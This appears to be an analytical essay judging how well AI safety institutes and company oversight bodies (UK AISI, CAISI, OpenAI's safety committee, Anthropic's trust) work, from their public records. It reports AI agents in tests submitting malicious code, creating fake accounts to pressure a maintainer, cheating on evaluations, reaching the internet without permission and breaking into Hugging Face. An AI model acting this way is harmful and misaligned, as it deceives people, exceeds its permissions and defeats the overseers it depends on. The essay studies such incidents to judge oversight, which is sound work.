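Both totals are rough. The AISI figure leaves out its separate list of research papers and everything since late October. Entries on the CAISI list are undated, so a few may be more than a year old, and the list omits the May agreements. The two institutes wrote the assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 together, so it appears in both columns.

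AISI published about three times as much as CAISI on about eight times the money. CAISI therefore published more per million dollars, at 1.4 posts against roughly 0.6 for AISI. This is a weak measure of productivity, because one post may be a partnership announcement and another the result of months of testing.

Confidential work distorts the count even more. The two websites list only two public reports on pre-launch tests that CAISI ran under an agreement with an American developer. They cover Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and both date from late 2024, when CAISI still had its original name. If all of the 40 or more evaluations were of this kind, the public has seen a full report on at most one in twenty. Companies may have described some of the others in their system cards.

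An institute can also publish a great deal without affecting any release. AISI's 22 research posts include a pilot study of how much AI raises office workers' productivity and a paper on how the wording of a question makes a chatbot more flattering. Both are reasonable subjects for a government to study, but no company is likely to postpone a model because of them. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports useful advice from France's institute that evaluators with limited resources should first identify which decision their work will inform and what result would change the next step.

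### Signs that a test changed something

Better evidence would be that a company fixed a flaw before launch because an institute found it, or changed a launch date because of a test. None of the 46 titles and summaries on AISI's blog mentions either. This check is crude, because the full posts may describe fixes, and a company may prefer to announce a fix itself.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have used the flaws to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also credited AISI with more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. OpenAI had an interest in looking cooperative, but its account is specific and is some evidence that both institutes made products safer. The flaws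 in ChatGPT Agent were found after its release, though, so they are not an example of a test delaying a launch.

Findings in system cards are easier to look for, but the company chooses what to include. A card that quotes an institute shows that the company received the results and was willing to print some of them. To learn whether the results changed anything, a reader has to compare the safeguards the institute tested with those at launch.

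The most encouraging part of AISI's record is that it has published unfavourable results. On 28 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that other people will install. AISI published this finding even though it depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access. In July it had also reported that it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which casts some doubt on its own scores as well as on the models.

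### AISI's own incident

The institute's most revealing publication of the year was about 19 unsanctioned actions that AI agents took in its own cybersecurity tests. The institute discovered in July 2026 that agents had acted against real people unconnected to the tests, and it disclosed this on 4 August. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) described the tests as permissive and noted that they involved real external systems.

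AISI (2026) found that, in the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real harm followed. AISI had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. Alspach (2026) pointed out in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

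AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. Most testing resumed around 1 October. Three weeks later, AISI published an analysis of why the model had behaved as it did.

An incident log for AISI would therefore contain a disclosure within weeks, a pause, named fixes and a follow-up, which is close to what a working body should produce. The disclosure was perhaps less voluntary than it looks, since a stranger had received the malicious code and might have gone public. But AISI published much more than the short apology it could have issued.

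The incident also counts against AISI in one respect. If it had to add live monitoring afterwards, nobody had been watching the tests closely enough, even though they were meant to find out whether the agents were dangerous. Companies also kept releasing models in August and September, and any released during the pause may have missed AISI's hardest cyber tests, so an outsider should ask which ones did.

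AISI has since resumed reporting bad news about other people's systems. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found in pre-release tests that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### What outsiders have asked of AISI

In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their models. It wanted the government to name any that had refused. It also asked which models the institute had tested before release, what it had found, and whether the developers had changed anything as a result.

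Those are still the right questions. A list of tested models would show how many AISI has tested in total, which its blog does not, and the answers about changes would show how often its findings mattered.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in 2024 that voluntary testing gives companies too much control. It said AISI needs legal powers, including a right of access to models and some way to hold back unsafe ones. The argument against such powers is that engineers may share more with a partner than with a regulator, and AISI's early access suggests that cooperation has worked tolerably well so far. But under a voluntary system, the company that most needs testing can decline it, and the public may never find out.

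On this evidence, AISI is very unlikely to be neglectful, because a neglectful institute would hardly run these tests and publish embarrassing results. Capture also looks unlikely, because several of the results embarrass companies that AISI depends on, although outsiders cannot see what it has agreed to leave out. Its most likely weakness is a lack of power. AISI has probably improved some safeguards, but there is much less reason to think it could stop a company from releasing a model that AISI considered unsafe.

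### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI both tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results together. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to let anyone download its weights, the numbers that make up the model, by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

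The testers used two main exercises. The first was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. In the second exercise, the testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind, which lets the attacker run any code on the target's machine. The strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

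The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They cautioned that the results were preliminary and that the simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

The testing was quick and useful. A security team could learn, four days before the planned release of the weights, that the model could attack a small, poorly defended network. It was weaker as oversight, because the assessment does not record any change that Moonshot made in response, and no institute can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. The report is good evidence that both institutes were active in July, but no evidence that either could influence the release.

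### What CAISI's silence can show

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that changed CAISI's position. In October, Lawfare, a legal publication, described the result as a voluntary framework under which the government can get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) summarised the agencies' roles in a letter dated 26 June. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and set the threshold above which a model is covered. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

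That last rule could matter more for safety than secrecy towards the public, because a developer cannot fix a flaw that nobody has told it about.

A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

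Most of the White House's framework for testing AI models remains hidden. The White House finished it in August but did not release it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and received 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026) thought these pages revealed very little of the framework, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In November the government declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

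An investigator applying the earlier checks therefore cannot assess the referral route. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) states that CAISI has a role in the framework, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites reports that the role will be "crucial". Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell which models go to CAISI, which go only to the NSA, or what either agency can do about a bad result.

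The government can block a model. On 12 June, as Lawfare recounted, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Transformer reported that the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff had pressed the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. CAISI is part of that department but cannot impose export controls itself, so the episode shows the department's power and who has influence over it.

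Under these conditions, CAISI's silence about American models is almost no evidence of neglect, because CAISI would obey an instruction not to publish whether or not it was doing its job. Even without the instruction, if only one catch in twenty became public, six quiet months would be just 1.1 times as likely from an inactive body as from a working one, according to the formula for silence.

The centre's silence is selective, which makes it better evidence of who controls what the centre says. ABC News's report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research is too broad. After the reported instruction, CAISI published assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In October it issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents get out of control. The last practice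 is to share information publicly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed in November and asks for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much an AI system helps people with a task.

All four model assessments on CAISI's list for 2026 concern Chinese models. This has innocent explanations. Studying foreign models is part of CAISI's mission, and anyone can download and test the ones it assessed, so a report on them reveals few secrets. A report on an unreleased American model could expose a flaw or a trade secret.

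But AISI published cyber evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and its finding about GPT-6 Astra in September. So an institute can publish something about leading American models without revealing dangerous details. The June instruction cannot be the whole explanation either, because the last full evaluation of an American model on CAISI's list of updates is the one of o1 in December 2024, eighteen months before the instruction.

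CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally, and Reuters, citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry. Supporters of the move expect more attention and perhaps more money, and a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. No published finding has changed as a result, so either side could be right. A law giving CAISI a permanent basis would help protect it from political pressure, as Transformer argues, but would not by itself require anyone to publish.

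CAISI is probably under-resourced and under instructions to keep quiet. The evidence that it lacks resources is strong, because even its supporters in government think it needs more money, and it has no permanent leader. The reports of the instructions come from unnamed sources, but CAISI's publications since June are consistent with them. There is little evidence that it is neglecting its work, because it has completed 40 evaluations and assessed Kimi K3 within a week. Outsiders cannot tell whether its secret tests since June have been good or whether developers have acted on them. Someone with clearance could find out by counting the models tested since 2 June and the changes that developers then made.

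### Two quieter institutes and the network

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. Canada announced its own that November, with C$50 million over five years. That is about C$10 million a year, less than the US CAISI gets. Neither institute decides whether a company may release a model. They mostly work on research, testing methods and guidance, so no one should expect them to refuse or delay releases.

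Few of the companies that build the most powerful models are Japanese or Canadian, so the Japanese and Canadian institutes may see very few serious flaws before a launch. Their silence is therefore little evidence of how well they are working. A fairer measure would be whether companies and other evaluators use their methods.

Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members include the European Union, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, on how outside evaluators should choose tests, make results comparable and keep records.

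Joint guidance can make a quiet member look busier than it is, because the document carries all ten members' names however much each contributed. An investigator should look for work that one institute signed alone. In AISI's blog post about the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute is named as the author of a paper on what evaluators should share, while Japan's appears only in the list of members. One blog post is slight evidence, but it gives slightly less reason to suspect Canada's institute of neglect. Japan's institute may have done more elsewhere.

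The standard in the Canadian paper would also be a good one for the larger institutes. Under it, evaluators should disclose what a test was for and how they ran it, and withhold only sensitive details, such as the questions in a test about biological weapons or the methods that defeat a model's safeguards. AISI comes fairly close to this in its published evaluations. CAISI does too in its reports on Chinese models, but not for American ones.

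We don't yet know whether Japan's and Canada's institutes are working, but there is no particular reason to suspect neglect. The most useful facts to learn next would be how many technical staff each has, whether any company gives it models before release, and whether anyone has changed a test or a product because of its advice.

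## Assessing OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee publishes far less than the British institute. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from an agreement with a regulator, testimony in a lawsuit, and reports that followed a serious accident. These sources are enough to run most of the earlier checks, although some are inconclusive.

### How the committee began

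OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024 to advise it on safety and security, as Alger (2024) reported in *OpenAI Board establishes Safety and Security Committee*. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. The committee was not independent at that stage, because its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several managers whose work it was reviewing.

Altman left the committee in September 2024, when OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

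Under the new arrangement, managers would brief the committee on safety tests before "major model releases". The committee and the full board could together delay a launch until OpenAI addressed the committee's concerns. The committee had already reviewed the o1 model's safety tests, so outsiders knew of one case it had handled.

The committee learns about a model mainly when managers brief it before a major release, so it could miss models that OpenAI uses only for research, a weakness that mattered in 2026. OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports and contact with safety staff. These could bring internal models to its attention, but only if someone thinks they are worth mentioning.

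### Powers under the California memorandum

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation.

The California Attorney General's memorandum confirmed the committee's power to halt releases. It also required the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That right has to match the practice before the restructuring. Outsiders had never seen that practice, so they cannot tell how far the right extends.

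On safety and security issues, the committee's members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

Kolter cannot be a director of the company while he chairs the committee, but he can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the same safety information as its directors. If managers keep a problem from the directors, he will not learn about it through this access.

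The foundation can also get information by using staff, technology and other resources that the company must provide free of charge when the foundation reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore probably have its own analysts if that board insisted, so a shortage of staff might be the foundation's choice rather than the company's.

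Even the attorney general has no guaranteed way to observe the committee's work. The foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the regular meetings set out in the memorandum are with senior managers and a different foundation committee, which handles mission and strategy.

### What outsiders could see at each date

| Date | What outsiders could learn | What they still could not see |
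|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The committee existed and had 90 days to review safeguards | How it would work afterwards |
| September 2024 | Its members, its power to delay a launch, and one model it had reviewed | The board resolution that defined its authority |
| October 2025 | The powers that OpenAI had promised California | The contract behind the approval right |
| November 2025 | Kolter would not discuss whether it had held back a release | Whether it had |
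| May 2026 | It had formally requested two delays and caused others | Which models, when, why and for how long |
| July 2026 | Managers were briefing it about the Hugging Face attack | Whether it had heard about the earlier warning signs |
| August 2026 | What OpenAI's staff had known, and when | What the committee had asked or decided |

Outsiders could learn almost nothing from Kolter's refusal to answer in November, because the confidentiality he cited would apply equally whether the committee had held back several models or none.

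In the same interview, Kolter said that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). In hindsight, that may have been a hint that the committee was active, but the chair of an idle committee could have described its powers in the same words.

### What Kolter's testimony is worth

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused Altman and his deputy of turning the organisation into a moneymaking business behind his back. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter said that besides the two formal requests, the committee had "many other times" asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had delayed the model.

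Lopatto and Field (2026), reporting live on the trial, also recorded the two formal requests, so the figure does not depend on which quotations a campaign chose.

How much the two requests prove depends on how many serious faults the committee had a chance to catch. The committee became independent in September 2024, about 20 months before the testimony. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that a working body catches 80 percent of faults, one that isn't working catches 5 percent, and each catch leads to a formal request.

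| Serious faults in 20 months | Requests expected if working | Requests expected if asleep | What exactly two requests suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (two a year) | 2.7 | 0.17 | Working, by 21 to 1 |
| 6.7 (four a year) | 5.3 | 0.33 | Working, by 1.7 to 1 |
| 10 (six a year) | 8 | 0.5 | Asleep, by 7 to 1 |

The likelihood ratio in favour of "working" is 16² × exp(−0.75n), where n is the number of faults. Each request is 16 times as likely from a working body (80% against 5%), but each additional fault makes a total of only two requests weaker evidence that the committee is working. Two requests are more than an inactive committee would usually make and fewer than a busy one should make. Without knowing the number of faults, we can't tell from the formal requests alone whether the committee is working.

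The informal delays help the committee's case more. If just four of them were also responses to serious faults, even the last row would favour "working" by thousands to one. The model is too simple to support odds that high, but the evidence would clearly favour "working". In his quoted testimony, Kolter doesn't say how many informal delays there were or what the extra data showed. Some may have happened only because managers sent incomplete papers.

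Kolter was under oath, but OpenAI was defending itself in the trial and stood to gain if its nonprofit looked powerful. He also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. That could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays were short and caused little disruption. Knowing how long each delay lasted would help readers judge which explanation is right.

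The trial did not resolve any of this. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, contains enough dates to build a log of what its staff knew and when. In that log, Day 0 is the approximate date when a team first saw signs of trouble.

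| Date | Day | What staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 0 | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | 32 | Responders trace a security alert to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | 40 | After an internal service crashes, responders find that an intruder has gained administrator control of it |
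| 7 July | 42 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after repairs |
| 11–13 July | 46–48 | Agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 July | 51 | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19 July | 54 | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | 55 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | 56 | OpenAI announces its part in the attack |

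The earliest public sign that the committee knew came on day 56, when OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new controls and their effects. The briefings had presumably begun by then, but the committee may have heard nothing before day 55.

The committee probably did not know about the May sighting, because news of it had not travelled far inside the company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI admitted that it had been weak at passing on early warnings and that this contributed to the incident. Axios' headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), fairly summarises the company's failure, but the log does not show that the committee ignored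 a warning.

A better test of the committee is whether it had made sure it would hear of incidents. Boeing's directors lacked safety information largely because they had never set up a way to receive it. OpenAI's plan, published after the attack, includes new rules on how serious an incident must be before staff escalate it, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a test. If OpenAI had to clarify these points in August, they were probably vague or missing in May. The published outline of the plan has no rule for when the committee must hear of an incident.

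Some of the warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Agents often behave oddly in tests, and Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". A committee of part-time directors could not review every such incident. But by 5 July responders knew that an intruder had taken control of an internal service, and OpenAI resumed the tests two days later. Even without knowing what came next, it would have been reasonable to have a rule that sent incidents that severe to the committee.

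The committee could also have asked about monitoring. OpenAI uses software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran this on many large training runs and on most of the coding agents its staff used, but not on these hacking tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In March, the company had published an article about how it monitored its internal coding agents. That gave the committee an obvious reason to ask which activities the software did not cover, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

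Anthropic and Meta have disclosed or faced reports of similar incidents, so such a failure doesn't set OpenAI's committee apart. However, *Not For Private Gain* argues that OpenAI's incident was the only one that staff discovered early and then failed to fix properly.

The committee's best-known power, its veto over releases, could not have stopped the model in this incident, because nobody planned to release it. The committee's remit also covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", so it was entitled to ask about the tests. But if managers brief it mainly before major releases, an internal model can do a great deal before the committee hears about it.

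OpenAI has revealed little about what the committee did afterwards. In July the company promised a review overseen by the committee, and it later said it would discuss the completed review with the committee. The technical report ends by stating that the committee provides "independent Board-level oversight" of safety and security. That describes the committee's job but not any question it asked or change it demanded. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published their own findings on the agents' behaviour the same day, so the public learned much more about the outside evaluators' work than about the committee's.

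### Who held back the Astra models?

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. The company would slow Astra's development until suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, required the slowdown.

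Eleven days later, the company disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said it was hard to judge whether the new security measures were adequate because OpenAI had not yet published its full account of the attack.

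That account still described the largest run as on hold while staff gathered more evidence that the models were safe to train. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, two days after publishing the account. A committee with the right to approve safety decisions should have had a say in the restart. The restart would be a good test of what that right covers, because OpenAI would only need to say whether and when the committee approved it, which would reveal nothing about the model.

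That autumn OpenAI decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. OpenAI presented the decision as its own, so the committee's role is unclear, even though the outcome looks like successful oversight. The committee may have refused the model, or the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may have advised against it. Managers may also have expected the committee to object and dropped the release before asking it.

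The cancelled release is therefore good evidence that somebody at OpenAI applies a safety standard, but weak evidence about the committee, because a company can hold back a model even if its board does nothing. A dated record of who first objected would show whether the committee deserves credit. The committee did request two delays, but outsiders could not see those requests at the time. So far, the public has been unable to match any particular delay to the committee.

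The Preparedness Framework is a reason for doubt. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year and to update it before any model reached a critical level of ability. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the company had not updated it since April 2025. The framework had no safeguards ready for a model like Astra, so OpenAI had to improvise them. It also did not mention the committee's power to halt a release that the risk thresholds would allow.

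OpenAI promised to "review and potentially update" the framework, so it could have kept its promise by reviewing the framework and changing nothing. But a careful reviewer would probably have noticed that the framework described a corporate structure that no longer existed. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee would approve a new safety framework covering model launches. If the committee was responsible for keeping these rules current, the outdated description is the best public evidence that it neglected part of its work. However, the Safety Advisory Group also oversees the framework and may deserve more of the blame.

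The committee's sources of information have changed too. Kolter testified that OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff included a preparedness team. OpenAI disbanded that team in the summer. An outsider should ask who now measures dangerous abilities, and whether that person can go to the committee without a manager's permission.

### Staff and overlapping boards

Those 200 people work for the company, not the committee. Almost a year after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. This is stronger evidence that it had no such staff than it would be at most company boards, because the foundation had announced other hires, including people to run its grants, and would have had good reason to announce a safety analyst too.

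At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the foundation had staff for AI safety research. He answered that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so he may have been speaking loosely, but that is an odd way to describe a foundation whose committee can forbid a release.

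In September, all of the foundation's ten directors except Kolter were also directors of the company. The committee's other members are therefore reviewing launches by a business they help run. The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training in their separate duties, but training cannot give them a second source of information or make them forget the company's plans.

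According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named to the committee in 2024. His company's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer and presumably benefits when OpenAI releases better models. This may give him a reason to favour a launch, though it doesn't show that he has ever done so.

The foundation has its own financial interest in the company. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September, and it will receive extra shares if the company's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that this could bias the committee towards speed. The rule against considering shareholders' interests should prevent that, but the foundation is a shareholder that spends its money on causes such as curing diseases. A committee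 member could therefore lean towards a release to raise money for those causes.

Not For Private Gain also graded OpenAI on 20 commitments from the restructuring. It rated five as "compliant" and presumed compliance with another eight, in several cases because nobody outside OpenAI had seen evidence either way. It classed three as potentially breached, including the duties to put the mission first on safety and to give the foundation enough resources. It rated the commitment about the committee's power to halt releases as "compliant" because of Kolter's testimony, and would only have presumed compliance without the lawsuit.

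### The October 2026 deadlines

A second director was supposed to be serving only on the foundation's board by 28 October 2026. OpenAI had not named one by early September, and David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors it added in July, joined both boards. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI has complied by comparing the two boards' lists of directors. The memorandum refers to a "current" director, so on a strict reading someone who was a director in October 2025 has to leave the company's board, and appointing a newcomer would not be enough.

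A second independent director would help the committee most by joining it. Half of the four-member committee would then owe no duty to the company. The memorandum does not require the director to join, so OpenAI could meet the deadline without changing the committee.

OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due at about the same time. The memorandum requires the report to demonstrate progress towards the mission, but it doesn't mention the committee, so a report about medical grants and cheaper software might comply. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee had delayed models, what resources it had, and how it learned of safety incidents. Outsiders should look for those three answers first, and expect dates and numbers rather than a description of the committee's duties.

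### A verdict on each explanation

The evidence suggests different explanations for different parts of the committee's work. The evidence about releases is much stronger than the evidence about what happens inside OpenAI before them.

| Explanation for silence | Verdict | Document that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Few problems arise | Very unlikely, given two formal delays and the Hugging Face attack | A list of all the models the committee reviewed, with the serious faults found in each |
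| It works without publishing | Likely for releases, at least until May 2026 | The two requests for delay, if they turned out to be trivial or to match delays that managers already planned |
| Neglect | Unlikely for releases, but possible for internal testing and the safety framework | The committee's agendas and minutes from January to July 2026 |
| Capture | Possible because of the members' other roles, but without direct evidence | A record of launches that the committee approved against the advice of safety staff |
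| Starved body | The most likely main weakness | The agreement on resources, together with a dated list of incidents reported to the committee |
| Lack of power | Unlikely for releases, but unclear for internal models | The contract behind the approval right and the board resolution of September 2024 |

The committee was more likely starved of information than neglectful, because the failures before the Hugging Face attack began several levels below it. Even the leaders of the incident response lacked the most important fact. The committee had no known staff who might have found that fact independently, and the model would probably never have come up for a release review.

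The two explanations are hard to separate because the foundation's board has the final say on what resources the foundation needs. If the minutes show that the committee asked for analysts and reports on internal tests and did not get them, it was starved of resources. If it never asked, neglect is more likely, and giving it more staff would fix only part of the problem.

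## Assessing other AI company boards and trusts

OpenAI's committee can halt a release itself, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the people who could halt one. The Trust's power is less direct and harder to observe from outside. Other oversight bodies at AI companies have ranged from a joint approval board to a council that Google dissolved before its first meeting.

### What Anthropic's trust can do

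The special share that lets the trust elect a majority of the directors carries no general shareholder vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

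Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that one of the trust's seats has additional approval requirements. If the founders or the board must give that approval, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own, which is less than a majority.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. Sharma describes one exception, in which both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. It applies when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. This is the closest thing the trust has to a veto over a model. Anthropic could say how often the rule has applied, and what the trust decided, without revealing anything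 about the models.

In other cases, trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to go through the board. They would need to hear about the release in time, find a majority of directors willing to forbid it, and replace any of their own appointees who refused. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on such decisions.

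### How the trust has used its power

In 2023 the trust could elect one of five directors, and Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. Its first appointee, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in May 2024. That month, Anthropic told *Time* magazine that the trust would be able to elect a majority by the end of the year. But its second appointee, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, did not join until May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, followed in early 2026. From April, the trust's appointees held four of the seven seats. This was within the original four years but about 16 months after the date Anthropic gave *Time*.

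They kept that majority for about a month. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, as loops reported. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he would have decided if the trust's three appointees had voted to stop a release and the other three had disagreed.

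The vacancy is the best public evidence that the trust has neglected its job. Finding a director for a company about to go public can be slow, and the extra approval may have caused some of the delay. But for more than four months, the trust lacked the majority that its supporters cite as its main power.

The trust has also had trouble keeping members, and only its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains of the original five. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, joined in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). His move shows other trustees that a senior job at Anthropic is a possible next step, which could tempt them to favour the company, though it doesn't show that he did so himself. A waiting period before trustees can take such jobs would reduce that temptation.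 Anthropic also has a say in who joins the trust, because the trustees consult it when choosing new members.

The trustees in late October were Shah, who runs a global health organisation; a national security expert; a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and an astrophysicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this group looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and one of the first trustees, left in 2024. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, but he got only an observer's seat on the company's board.

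The board's safety and risk committee has a similar gap in expertise. Its members are Liddell and Narasimhan, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. As the trust's appointees, they are more independent of the founders than most of the board. But neither is an AI specialist, so they probably depend on Anthropic's staff to explain the risks.

The trust's appointments show that it is active, and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust. Better evidence that it is working would be an appointment, removal or objection that management had resisted. The public knows of none. The trustees may have approved of everything Anthropic did, or they may not have wanted to confront management.

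### The argument that the trust is powerless

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, argued that outsiders could not rule out that Anthropic's investors could easily overrule the trust. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it had not published the size of that majority or the trust agreement. The essay suggested that anyone who read the agreement might immediately conclude that the trust had no real power.

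The override had at least been disclosed. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described three ways to make an amendment: the trustees could agree on it with the board, they could agree on it with the shareholders, or a very large majority of shareholders could act alone. The majority shareholders needed to act alone would rise as the trust gained power.

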